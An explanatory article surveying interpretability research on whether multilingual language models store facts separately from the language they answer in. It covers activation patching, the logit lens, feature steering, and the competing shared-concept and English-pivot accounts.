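# Do language models recall facts separately from the language they answer in?

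## What the question is, and the background it needs

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that has learned from text in many languages and can answer the same question in most of them. For example, it continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "La capital de Francia es" with "París". Both answers depend on the same fact. The question is whether the model finds that fact by one mechanism and chooses the language of the answer by another, or holds the fact once for English and again for Spanish. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has asked whether a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" run in parallel, or whether there is some cross-lingual core.

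A *fact triple* is a fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). In *factual recall*, the prompt names only the subject and the relation, and the model produces the object from its weights, the numbers fixed by training. The *output language* is the human language the model answers in.

When a language model answers the same question in two languages, its weights are the same both times, but the input and output words differ. The dispute is about the computation in between, so it helps to know what that computation consists of.

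### How a transformer chooses the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an English model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 50,000 of them and splits the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 48 in that model. Every layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for "multilayer perceptron"), and each adds its output to the vector already there:

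$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at token position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what attention adds, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what the MLP adds. The running sum at each position is called the *residual stream*. Because layers add to the stream, researchers can break the final vector down into the contributions of single components. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that several standard methods rely on this property.

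Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several *heads*. A head computes a weight for every position up to the current one, then adds a transformed mixture of the vectors at those positions, dominated by the ones with high weights, to the vector at the current position. Information flows only forward through the text, so in "The capital of France is", the vector at "France" can receive information from "capital" but not from "is".

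The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. Each number the nonlinear function outputs is the activation of one *neuron*. The first matrix determines which patterns activate a neuron, and the second determines what an active neuron adds to the residual stream. Many researchers therefore describe MLP layers as a key-value memory, in which, for example, the key is a pattern typical of France and the value is information about France.

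After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at the final position, here the one at "is". It multiplies that vector by a matrix to get a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and in the simplest setting the model outputs the most probable token. Anything the network has computed about France at the position of "France" must therefore reach the position of "is" through attention, and likewise for "Francia" and "es" in Spanish. The choice between "Paris" and "París" depends on the same final vector, so fact and language are hard to separate using the output alone.

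### Recall in three steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this route in GPT-2 and GPT-J, two English models released in 2019 and 2021. For each model they collected about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). They then used a method they call *attention knockout*, which blocks attention from the last position to selected earlier positions over several neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking attention to the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45 percent in earlier layers.

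Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does. To find out what the subject's vector contains by the time attention draws on it, Geva and colleagues used a method now known as the *logit lens*. It takes a vector from the middle of the network, treats it as if it were the final one, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the top tokens for the vector at the end of "Iron Man" include "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". The lens is an approximation, and it is less accurate in early layers. In a multilingual model, it can also show which language the highest-scoring tokens belong to at each layer.

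From these experiments came an account of recall in three steps:

1. In the early layers, the vector at the last token of the subject fills up with attributes of the subject. Geva and colleagues call this enrichment.
2. Information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector and add it at the last token.

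The evidence for enrichment is that close to half of the top 50 tokens in the subject's vector were words that Wikipedia passages use in connection with that subject. That share fell by about 88 percent when the experimenters switched off ten consecutive early MLP layers, and by less than 30 percent when they switched off attention instead. To study extraction, they applied the lens to what each attention layer adds at the last position. In 68 percent of prompts, at least one of these additions had the model's eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31 percent for the MLP layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads do select a particular fact, such as the capital, from everything the vector holds about a subject like France.

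This account is now historical, but in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) still describe something close to it as the canonical picture, with the refinement that several mechanisms add up to produce the answer.

The finding about the order of events at the last token has held up best, and the method that confirmed it, *activation patching*, is central to the multilingual debate. An experimenter copies an internal vector from one run, the donor, into the same place in another run, the receiver, and observes how the answer changes. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) did this with the vector at the last token in four newer models. Suppose the receiver's prompt asks for the capital of France. If a donor that asks for the capital of Japan changes the answer to "Tokyo", the vector already carried the specific answer. If a donor that asks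 for the language of Japan changes it to "French", the vector carried the relation, and the country came from the receiver's prompt. At the best layer for each model, 79 to 86 percent of patches gave an answer of the "French" kind and at most 11 percent gave one of the "Japanese" kind. Patches of the "Tokyo" kind began to work reliably only 10 to 16 layers later than patches that transferred the relation. The donor and receiver can be in different languages, and several experiments in later sections patch an English vector into a Spanish or Russian run.

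Later studies also support enrichment, but show a less orderly process. A team at Google DeepMind studied how the model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. The first two layers gather the pieces of the name at its last token, the next five MLP layers look up the sport, and later attention heads extract it. The lookup worked almost as well when the prompt contained only the name, which suggests that the model retrieves such attributes even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that the subject's vector was ready, on average, after about layer 5 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 in Qwen3 8B. Preparing it usually took several layers, though, and in about four fifths of cases a second, deeper set of layers could do the same work. These models don't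 store a fact in a single place, which matters for any attempt to find one location for their knowledge of French geography.

The roles of attention and MLPs in factual recall vary by model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the role of early MLP layers in GPT and Llama models, but found that the earliest attention layers contributed more in models based on Qwen. Recall is also more complicated for facts that change over time. For example, "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has no single right continuation unless the prompt gives a year. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, found that the year acts by two parallel routes, one through the subject's vector and one straight to the last token.

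All of that work used English prompts. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) repeated the older experiments on three multilingual models and found broadly the same process. Subject information again reached the last token in the later layers. The early MLP layers at the subject's last token were decisive in EuroLLM and mT5, but not in XGLM. In EuroLLM and XGLM, attention and the late MLP layers both extracted the object, whereas in the English models attention had done most of the extraction. The relation was also harder to trace, because tokens outside the subject still mattered in the later layers.

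Knockout and patching, as described so far, act on whole vectors or whole layers. One vector can hold both a fact and an output language, so some experiments need a smaller unit. On the usual account, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them, so many neurons respond to several unrelated things. This makes single neurons an awkward unit to use. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. A *sparse autoencoder* does this for the activations at one place in the model, and a *transcoder* does it for the step from an MLP's input to its output. Each direction is called a *feature*, and a person can name what many features mean after reading the texts that activate them.

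Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built such a replacement for the MLP layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the team suppressed the features for Texas and activated the features for California, identified from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intervention changed the state without changing the request for a capital. Changing a feature's strength in this way is one form of *steering*. A multilingual version of the experiment would change only the features tied to Spanish, leaving those for France and "capital" alone, and check whether the answer changes from "París" to "Paris".

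### Three senses of "separable"

That imagined experiment tests whether fact and language are separable, but "separable" can mean at least three things here, and a result that supports one may not settle the others.

*Independent variation* means that an experimenter can change the fact inside the model without changing the output language, and can change the language without changing the fact. In the Spanish run, replacing France with Japan should make the model write "Tokio", the Spanish spelling. If it writes "Tokyo", the replacement has changed the language as well as the fact. Keeping France and changing the language to English should make the model write "Paris" instead of "París".

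*Separate components* means that different neurons, attention heads or features carry the fact and the output language. The two can vary independently even without separate components. For example, the same neurons could add both a direction for Paris and a direction for Spanish to the residual stream, and an experimenter who knew both directions could still change one at a time.

*Shared storage* means that a model that learned a fact in only one language can recall it in any other language it knows. *Cross-lingual transfer* means using in one language something learned in another. Whether it happens is a question about training as much as about any single run. Models do better in some languages than in others. In tests by Fierro and colleagues, EuroLLM correctly completed 2,332 facts in English, 1,913 in Spanish, 799 in Turkish and 308 in Korean. Part of that gap comes from word order,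 because the test could use only sentences that end with the object. The rest might reflect facts that the model stores only for English, or just its sensitivity to how a question is phrased.

A model could pass every test of independent variation and still lack shared storage. Imagine one with two tables of facts, the first filled from English text and the second from Spanish text. The language of the prompt, $p$, determines which table supplies the answer. Both tables deliver it in the same internal code, a vector $c$ that stands for a city and belongs to neither language. A later stage combines $c$ with the output language $q$ to produce a word $w$:

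$$c = f_p(s, r), \qquad w = g(c, q)$$

where $s$ is the subject and $r$ the relation. Replace the $c$ for Paris with the one for Tokyo, and the city changes while the language stays. Replace $q$, and the language changes while the city stays. Both interventions succeed, and both concern only $g$.

If we train this model on English documents about an invented country, Velmora, whose capital is Tarsk, the new entry goes into the English table. The model then can't answer a Spanish question about Velmora, because $f_{\text{Spanish}}$ and $f_{\text{English}}$ are different functions. It would fail even if it had separate sets of neurons for $c$ and $q$. Patching experiments that start from facts the model can already recall in both languages would not reveal the two tables.

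Output language is also different from *fluency*, the general quality of a model's writing in a language. A model that writes "El capital de Francia es París" has the right fact and the right output language, but it makes a gender error, because "el capital" means financial capital and "la capital" means capital city. A model that answers the same Spanish question in faultless English is fluent but has the wrong output language. An intervention that ruins a model's Spanish grammar damages its fluency, which alone reveals little about how the model's output language is determined. In the sections that follow, "the language of the answer" always means the output language, not fluency.

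There are three competing views. On the shared-store view, the model stores each fact in a form that isn't specific to any language, and a separate process determines the language of the answer. On the pivot view, the model recalls the fact in English, its *pivot language*, and translates it in its last layers. On the language-by-language view, the model stores what it learned from Spanish text separately from what it learned from English text, so a fact can be stored for one language and missing for the other.

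## The view that facts are shared and the language is added separately

On the shared-store view, the early layers of a model turn words of any language into concepts, the middle layers work with those concepts, and the late layers put the result into words of the output language. The concepts themselves belong to no language. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) places them in "a shared abstract space where meanings exist". The fact that Paris is the capital of France would then be a relation between concepts, and the late layers would express the same result as "Paris" in English and "París" in Spanish.

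The most general form of the view comes from Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one hub region of the brain integrates meaning from sight, hearing and other sources. They propose that a language model has a comparable hub for its languages, as well as for computer code, images and sound. To test this for languages, they ran 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations through four models. A sentence's vector was closer to the vector of its translation than to that of an unrelated sentence, most clearly in the middle layers.

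Two vectors can be similar without the model using that similarity, so Wu and colleagues also tried steering. They took the difference between Llama 3's internal vectors for "Good" and "Bad" and added it while the model continued Spanish and Chinese texts. The difference between the English words shifted the sentiment of the continuations about as well as differences between Spanish or Chinese words did, with little loss of fluency. Sentiment is a broad property of a text, though, so a more precise test is to replace one concept with another and check whether the language changes.

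### Book and lemon

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran that test on the translation of single words. They first spell out what independence could mean for a vector. Let $z_{C^\ell}$ be the vector for concept $C$ as expressed in language $\ell$. Concept and language can vary independently if

$$z_{C^\ell} = z_C + z_\ell, \qquad z_C \in U, \quad z_\ell \in U^{\perp}$$

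Here $U$ is a subspace whose directions carry only concepts, and $U^{\perp}$ contains every direction at right angles to it. Together they span the whole space. If this decomposition holds, subtracting $z_{\text{Italian}}$ from the vector for "libro" (Italian for "book") and adding $z_{\text{Chinese}}$ gives the vector for 书, the Chinese word for "book". If concept and language are entangled, no such decomposition exists, and changing the language always disturbs the concept.

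Dumas and colleagues consider two hypotheses about how a model translates a French word into Chinese. Under H1, the model works out the output language from the prompt, identifies the concept, and maps the concept to a Chinese word in its last layers. This requires one decoding mechanism per output language. Under H2, the model has only a French version of the concept, so it needs a mechanism specifically for translating French concepts into Chinese ones. For ten languages, H1 requires ten mechanisms and H2 requires ninety, one for each ordered pair of languages.

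The first experiment used Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model trained mostly on English text. The donor prompt listed five German words with their Italian translations, then gave the German word for book and an open quotation mark where the Italian word should go. The receiver prompt used the same format for French to Chinese, and its last French word was the word for lemon. Dumas and colleagues copied the vector at the final quotation mark from the donor into the receiver, one layer at a time. They then measured the probabilities of the Italian and Chinese words for book and lemon. They did this for 200 pairs of prompts with different concepts.

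| Layer of the patch | Favoured answer | What the copied vector carried |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (lemon, in Chinese) | neither the donor's language nor its concept |
| about 12–16 | "limone" (lemon, in Italian) | the donor's language |
| about 17–31 | "libro" (book, in Italian) | the donor's language and its concept |

The middle row, layer 12, matters most. There, the vector at the last token already holds the equivalent of "answer in Italian", but not yet the word to translate. The patch therefore overwrites the instruction to answer in Chinese, and the remaining layers take the concept, lemon, from the receiver's own prompt. Dumas and colleagues suggest that the model may encode the language as a *function vector*, an internal vector that determines which operation later layers apply.

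So the output language changed while the concept stayed the same. This patch never produced the Chinese word for book, because by the time the concept reaches the prompt's last token, the output language is already there too. The experimenters then patched the last token of the word to be translated instead, overwriting its vector from a chosen layer onwards. The model answered with the Chinese word for book when the patch began between layers 0 and 15. After that, the prompt's last token has already received the information from the word.

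Both hypotheses can explain all of this. Under H2, the copied vector could be a German concept to which the model applied its German-to-Chinese mechanism. A vector that belonged to no single input language could distinguish between the hypotheses.

### The averaged concept

Dumas and colleagues made such a vector by averaging. They wrote prompts that translated BOOK from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean, took the vector at the end of the word in each, and patched the mean into the French-to-Chinese prompt. If the decomposition holds, the mean over $k$ prompts is

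$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{C^{\ell_i}} = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

If concepts are shared across languages, averaging their representations over several languages preserves the concept and mixes only the language-specific parts. If each language has its own version of the concept (H2), the mean is a blend of a German concept, a Dutch concept and so on. That blend may not correspond to any concept, the model has no mechanism for translating it, and the probability of the correct Chinese word should drop.

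Averaging across languages improved the model's translations. The experimenters also averaged over five different sets of example words while keeping to German and Italian, but this brought no improvement, which suggests that the gain came from mixing languages. They compare the effect to a majority vote, in which the other languages correct the model when it misreads the word in one language. Averaging across languages also improved translation in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, which was trained specifically to be multilingual. However, the stage at which the model wrote "lemon" in Italian was weaker in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5, which hints that these models work out language and concept at overlapping depths.

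The averaging test rules out H2 as stated, but not a position between the two hypotheses. In this view, each vector has a third part, $e_{C,\ell}$, specific to the combination of concept and language, such as whatever the model associates with "libro" but not with "book". Averaging over five languages shrinks that part along with the language parts, so the test would succeed even if every vector were partly entangled. The test shows that the common part is large enough for the model to use without the other parts. The test also doesn't depend on the two subspaces being at right angles. Dumas and colleagues leave room for subtler entanglement, and mention that they didn't study concepts like "Waldeinsamkeit", a German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods.

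Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter replication in *When Meanings Meet*. They tested 398 nouns on 26 checkpoints from the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word matched, where Dumas and colleagues had checked its first token. They left English and both languages of the receiving prompt out of the averages they patched in. For example, if the prompt asks for the French translation of the Estonian word for skirt, and the patch carries MILL from other languages, the patch succeeds if the model answers "moulin". For most language pairs, the model did at least as well with the patch as when it translated the same nouns in the ordinary way, and this was true from early in training.

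Körner and colleagues then had native speakers read the outputs, which showed that the higher score didn't mean the model had become better at translating. French "avocat" means both lawyer and avocado. The model translated it as "avocado" without the averaged vector and as "attorney" with it, which the test counted as correct. It also copied French "tour" unchanged into English, but wrote "tower" when the vector was added. Other languages use different words for the two senses of "avocat", so averaging over them removes the ambiguity of the French word. The result is still evidence of a concept shared across languages.

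The same study found limits to the sharing. Patching made translation from French and Spanish into English worse for the rarest words, which Körner and colleagues attribute to poorly aligned vectors for rare concepts. Many factual questions are about rare names, so results for common nouns may not apply to them. However, the shared vectors don't seem to be simply English. When the output language was Chinese or Russian, vectors from prompts that just copied an English word worked no better than averages over other languages, and sometimes worse.

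How much a model shares between languages also depends on its training. *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used concept patching to compare bilingual English–Japanese models. In the Japanese-to-English direction, patching produced the donor's concept in 39.8 percent of cases in the baseline model and in 58.8 percent after training with translated summaries. These are averages over patches that began at layers 0 to 14.

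### Whole sentences

Nouns are a narrow basis for a claim about meaning in general. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tested sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the vector at the last token of the prompt from the run that translated well into the one that translated badly. As a control, they copied the vector from a run translating a different sentence. If both vectors have the same effect, the vector can't be passing on the content of the sentence.

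In Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model from Google, a donor whose target was English began to switch the output to English at layers 15 and 16. The donor's sentence made no measurable difference to this switch, and adding one averaged vector to the receiver had the same effect as replacing its vector. The sentence's content began to matter at layer 17. From that layer on, when both runs were already writing in the same language, a donor with a matching sentence improved the translation and a donor with a different sentence damaged it.

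Qian and Scherrer found the same boundary in a four-choice reading test, using questions that the model got right in one language and wrong in another. A patch from the successful run gave 22 percent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 percent at layer 17, while accuracy stayed near chance with a patch from an unrelated question. Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order, though Llama's transitions were more gradual.

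These results show that language and content can vary independently in sentences as well as nouns, but only when the new language is English. Switching between closely related languages mostly failed. At best, 12 percent of outputs switched between Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, and 8 percent between Ukrainian and Russian. The switches that occurred began around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer conclude that the model first sets English as a default, then adds the content, and only later selects a particular other language. They patched one vector at one position, so the model may represent the choice between Nynorsk and Swedish elsewhere. The question of why English would be the default belongs with the pivot view.

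### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Patching a whole vector shows that it carries a concept or a language, but not which parts of the network produced them. Lindsey and colleagues instead looked for individual features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a map of which features influence which others on the way to the answer, and pruned it to the most influential features.

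The three graphs share a core in which features for smallness and for antonyms lead to features that promote words for "large". Another group of features responds to cues about the language, such as an opening quotation mark in a French text. This group activates features for "large" that are specific to that language, which in French produce "grand".

On this account, the computation has three parts: an operation (finding an antonym), an operand ("small") and an output language. The team changed each part while keeping the other two the same.

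| Swap | Where the features are | Strength: old / new features | Answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation: antonym to synonym | middle layers, last token | −5× / +6× | "little"; French "minuscule"; Chinese for "tiny" |
| Operand: small to hot | early layers, at the word "small" | −0.5× / +1.5× | "cold"; French "froid"; Chinese for "cold" |
| Output language | first few layers, last token | −5× / +6× | English prompt: Chinese for "big"; Chinese prompt: "grand"; French prompt: "big" |

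A strength of +6× means the experimenters set the new features to six times their activation in their source prompt. A strength of −5× means they set the old features to minus five times their original value. The synonym and heat features came from English prompts, yet they produced French answers in the French prompt and Chinese answers in the Chinese one. The synonym features took over at about the same strength, 4×, in all three languages.

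These swaps show independent variation in both directions, which goes further than the patching experiments. The language swap also used different features from the other two, which is some evidence for separate components. However, the strengths of the swaps are a reason for caution. The operand swap needed activations not far outside the normal range, but the other two needed values that the model would hardly reach by itself. Lindsey and colleagues, discussing how the same model declines to answer questions, take high strengths as a sign that they have found only part of a mechanism. They know that one part is missing for the antonym prompts, because the antonym features act on "large" partly by changing where attention heads attend, which their method can't trace. They also say that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published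 examples are successes.

They summarize the model as using a mixture of language-specific and language-independent circuits. The proportions depend on how one counts. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to survive pruning in all three graphs. So a feature can be active in both French and Chinese but matter for only one of the two answers.

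To test whether the overlap extends beyond a few prompts, the team took English paragraphs on many topics and their French and Chinese translations. For each pair of languages and each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle, where it was well above the level for unrelated paragraphs. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model with 18 layers, especially between Chinese and the other two languages. Anthropic puts its proportion of shared features at more than twice the smaller model's.

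In a preliminary follow-up in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found that the overlap grows with the length of the text. To check whether longer texts just accumulate chance matches, they compared the first and last sentences of English and French paragraphs. When the paragraphs were translations of each other, the last sentences shared more features than the first, but when the paragraphs were unrelated, the last sentences shared fewer. This suggests that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text, and that very short prompts may understate the overlap.

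*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found a similar division in models other than Claude. Those models had shared representations, and changing a small set of features in the final layers changed the output language. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features that had this effect were in the first few layers. Both findings can be right if early features detect the language of the text and late features determine the output words.

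### From words to facts

The main objection to all this evidence is that translating a word or naming its opposite isn't recalling a fact about the world. A prompt for the Chinese word for "citron" already names the concept, so the model only has to express it in Chinese and doesn't need to know where lemons grow. An antonym must come from the model's weights, but it is vocabulary, which models learn repeatedly from text in every language. The reading test supplies its facts in the passage, so the model doesn't have to recall them.

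These experiments show that the last step, $w = g(c, q)$, takes the concept and the output language as separate inputs. They barely test the lookup that supplies the concept, so the imaginary model with two tables of facts would give the same results in every swap described here. Dumas and colleagues also point out that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order of language and concept when they patched factual recall, which is a reason not to assume the results carry over.

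Lindsey and colleagues also traced two prompts that are closer to factual recall, "The capital of Peru is" and a question about the chemical symbol for gold, in the same three languages. Features for Peru, for capitals and for saying "Lima" were active in every version of the Peru prompt. In these prompts and a similar one about the colour of eggplants, between 10 and 58 percent of the paths through the graph ran through shared features, although these made up under 3 percent of its nodes. That is a large share for so few features, but at least 42 percent of the paths did not pass through them. The team also reports no multilingual swaps for these prompts, such as replacing Peru with Japan in the French version to see whether the answer became "Tokyo".

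The other result comes from a second experiment by Dumas and colleagues, in which the model had to define a concept instead of translating it. They patched in vectors averaged over several languages. The resulting definition was about as close to reference definitions as the one the model wrote when prompted with the word directly, and sometimes closer. Gemma 2 2B, Aya and other models gave similar results. A definition contains knowledge about the concept, such as that an apple is a fruit with red, yellow or green skin. But the patch covered every layer, so the vectors could have contained attributes that the model had already retrieved in the source languages.

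This view depends on whether the model looks up a subject's attributes before or after the languages converge. The model adds attributes to the subject's vector in the early layers, but vectors for the same meaning in different languages are most alike in the middle layers. If "France" and "Francia" have already converged when the lookup happens, one stored fact can serve both languages. If the lookup comes first, the model may need a separate entry for each, even if the results converge a few layers later. Hochman and colleagues found that this enrichment finishes after about layer 5 on average in Llama 3.1 8B, which leaves few layers for the languages to converge beforehand.

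For common words, at least, a model's French and Chinese share a representation that late layers can convert into either language. This counts against the extreme view that the two languages have nothing in common until the output. Such a representation would also make a single store of facts useful, because the model could state each fact in any language without a separate translation mechanism for every pair of languages. Anthropic goes further and suggests that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it when speaking another. The antonym experiment can't test that suggestion, since Claude has already seen words for "small" and "large" in all three languages.

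## The view that models recall in English and then translate

On the pivot view, a model that reads "La capital de Austria es" finds the answer in English, as "Vienna", and turns it into "Viena" in its last layers. Recall is then separate from the output language, because one English lookup serves Spanish, Korean and Turkish alike. It isn't separate from language as such, though, because it runs in the language that made up most of the training text. On the shared-store view, the lookup returns a concept $c$. On the pivot view, it returns an English answer $e$, which a further step $t$ translates into the output language $q$:

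$$e = f_{\text{English}}(s, r), \qquad w = t(e, q)$$

Recalling facts in English and then translating them would explain how a model can handle languages that were rare in its training text. Llama 2's training text was 89.7 percent English and only 0.13 percent Chinese, yet the model can complete simple Chinese prompts.

### From "fleur" to "flower" to 花

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the logit lens to look for an English stage inside Llama 2. They needed prompts whose next word was obvious and clearly belonged to one language, so they chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, as are their English equivalents. The model had to translate a word into Chinese, repeat a Chinese word, or fill in the missing word in a Chinese definition, such as that of a rock. At every layer, they used the lens to measure the probabilities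 of the Chinese word and its English equivalent.

When the model translated or filled gaps, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined, while the Chinese word's probability grew slowly and overtook it in the last few layers. For French "fleur", the middle layers decoded to "flower", although the prompt contained no English. The pattern held for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and for German, French and Russian as well as Chinese. In most languages, English came first even when the model only had to copy a word.

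It would be natural to conclude that Llama 2 translates from English. Wendler and colleagues were more cautious, because the lens registers only the part of a vector that points towards output words. To measure that part, they defined the *token energy* of a vector $h$. If $u_t$ is the output vector of token $t$, and the vocabulary has $v$ tokens, then

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t}\cos^2(h,u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{t,t'}\cos^2(u_t,u_{t'})}$$

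Energy measures how well a vector lines up with the output words, and a vector that does so as well as a typical token has an energy of about 1. In the 80-layer model, the energy stayed near 0.2 until layer 70, including all the layers where English led, and rose to about 0.3 as Chinese overtook it. Most of the vector's content in the layers where English led therefore had no direct bearing on the next word.

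They propose that the middle layers hold concepts, and that English words lie closest to those concepts because the model saw so much English. A small calculation shows how this could produce their result without any translation. With the concept part $z_C$ and the language part $z_\ell$ at right angles, as in the decomposition by Dumas and colleagues, suppose that the output vector of a word is

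$$u_{C,\ell} = a_\ell\, z_C + z_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ is how strongly the words of language $\ell$ line up with concepts. Now take a middle-layer vector that holds the concept and nothing else, $h = z_C$. Its score for each word is $h \cdot u_{C,\ell} = a_\ell \lVert z_C \rVert^2$. If $a_\ell$ is larger for English than for Chinese, "flower" beats 花, even though $h$ contains no English at all. The softmax then exaggerates the lead: an advantage of three points makes "flower" twenty times as probable. Wendler and colleagues conclude that the model's internal lingua franca is "not English but concepts", with a bias towards English.

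### Which words pass through English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, dispute that conclusion. They consider three hypotheses: a model might work in a space centred on its main training language, a language-neutral space, or a space specific to the language of the input and output. They argue for the first, with the space centred on English. Earlier experiments had asked for single words with one right answer, and the researchers wanted to see what happens when a model writes freely.

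Each of four models generated 720 sentences. For every word, GPT-4o checked whether an English equivalent or close synonym appeared among the words that the lens decoded from the model's layers. In Mandarin, it found one for 71 percent of words for Gemma 2 27B, 69 percent for Mixtral 8x22B, 55 percent for Llama 3.1 70B and 41 percent for Aya 23 35B, which has the most multilingual training of the four.

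Nouns and verbs often passed through English, but in Llama and Aya, prepositions, determiners and conjunctions rarely did. When Llama continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed English words for "eau", "lac" and "soleil" (water, lake and sun), but not for "du" or "le". "Du" and "le" have no exact English equivalents, but Dutch "en" does, and the lens didn't show "and" for it either. Answers to factual questions are mostly nouns and names, so they should be among the words most likely to pass through English. However, a concept space close to English would also produce English words in the middle layers.

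Schut and colleagues therefore used steering. They computed one topic vector per language from sentences about a topic such as animals. They then added each vector to the model's activations, together with a vector for the desired output language, and counted a success if the model used the topic word without lapsing into repetition. English topic vectors worked best, even better than those from the output language. They argue that in a truly universal space, vectors from every language should work equally well.

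An advantage for English in this experiment doesn't quite show that models recall in English and then translate. A model might represent the same concept more cleanly when the input is in English because it was trained on more English text. Llama 3.1 also splits English words into fewer tokens, with an average of 1.39 per word in this experiment, compared with 2.12 for German. The topic vectors were similar across languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. English had no such advantage when Körner and colleagues patched nouns with Chinese or Russian as the output language.

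### Ottawa in English and Dutch

Schut and colleagues also tested facts, using questions about capital cities in several languages. They began with *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. The experimenter adds noise to the name of the country until the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original vector at one position and layer and measures how far the probability of the capital recovers. In all four models, the vectors that helped recover the answer were in similar layers whatever the language. A single store of facts would produce this result, but so could separate English and Dutch stores in the same layers.

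A further experiment mixed the internal vectors for the same question in two languages:

$$\alpha\, h(\text{hoofdstad van Canada}) + (1-\alpha)\, h(\text{capital of Canada})$$

If each vector is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for its language, mixing the vectors keeps all of the Ottawa part and blends only the language parts. The models still answered correctly, at rates generally between their rates for the two languages. The output language did change, and they were most likely to answer in English. Schut and colleagues infer that the same fact probably has a common representation across languages.

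The test is lenient because an answer counted as correct if it named the city in either language. Two unrelated codes for Ottawa could pass, since both halves of the mixture push towards the same city. A stricter test would add the difference between the English vectors for Tokyo and Ottawa to the Dutch vector and check whether the model answers "Tokio". The shared-store view also predicts a common representation, so only the preference for English favours a pivot.

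### Other main languages, or none

If the middle layers look English because of the training text, training on a different mixture of languages should change which language appears there. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) compared Llama 2 with two models trained on far more Japanese. In Llama 2, the lens showed English and almost no Japanese. In Swallow, which had extra training on Japanese, it showed both, with English ahead. In LLM-jp, which was trained on equal amounts of the two, Japanese was ahead when the model was to answer in Chinese, and English was ahead when it was to answer in French.

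The LLM-jp result is hard to explain with a literal pivot, because we would not expect a model that recalls first and translates afterwards to recall in a different language for each output language. The result is easier to explain if the vector is already shifted towards the output language and the lens shows the nearest well-trained language.

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, found that the role of English also depended on training when models translated between other languages. English was a strong competitor in the middle layers of Llama 2, a weaker one in Aya 23 and weaker still in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. Other ways of reading the same vectors show less English than the logit lens does, so even the Llama 2 result depends partly on the method used.

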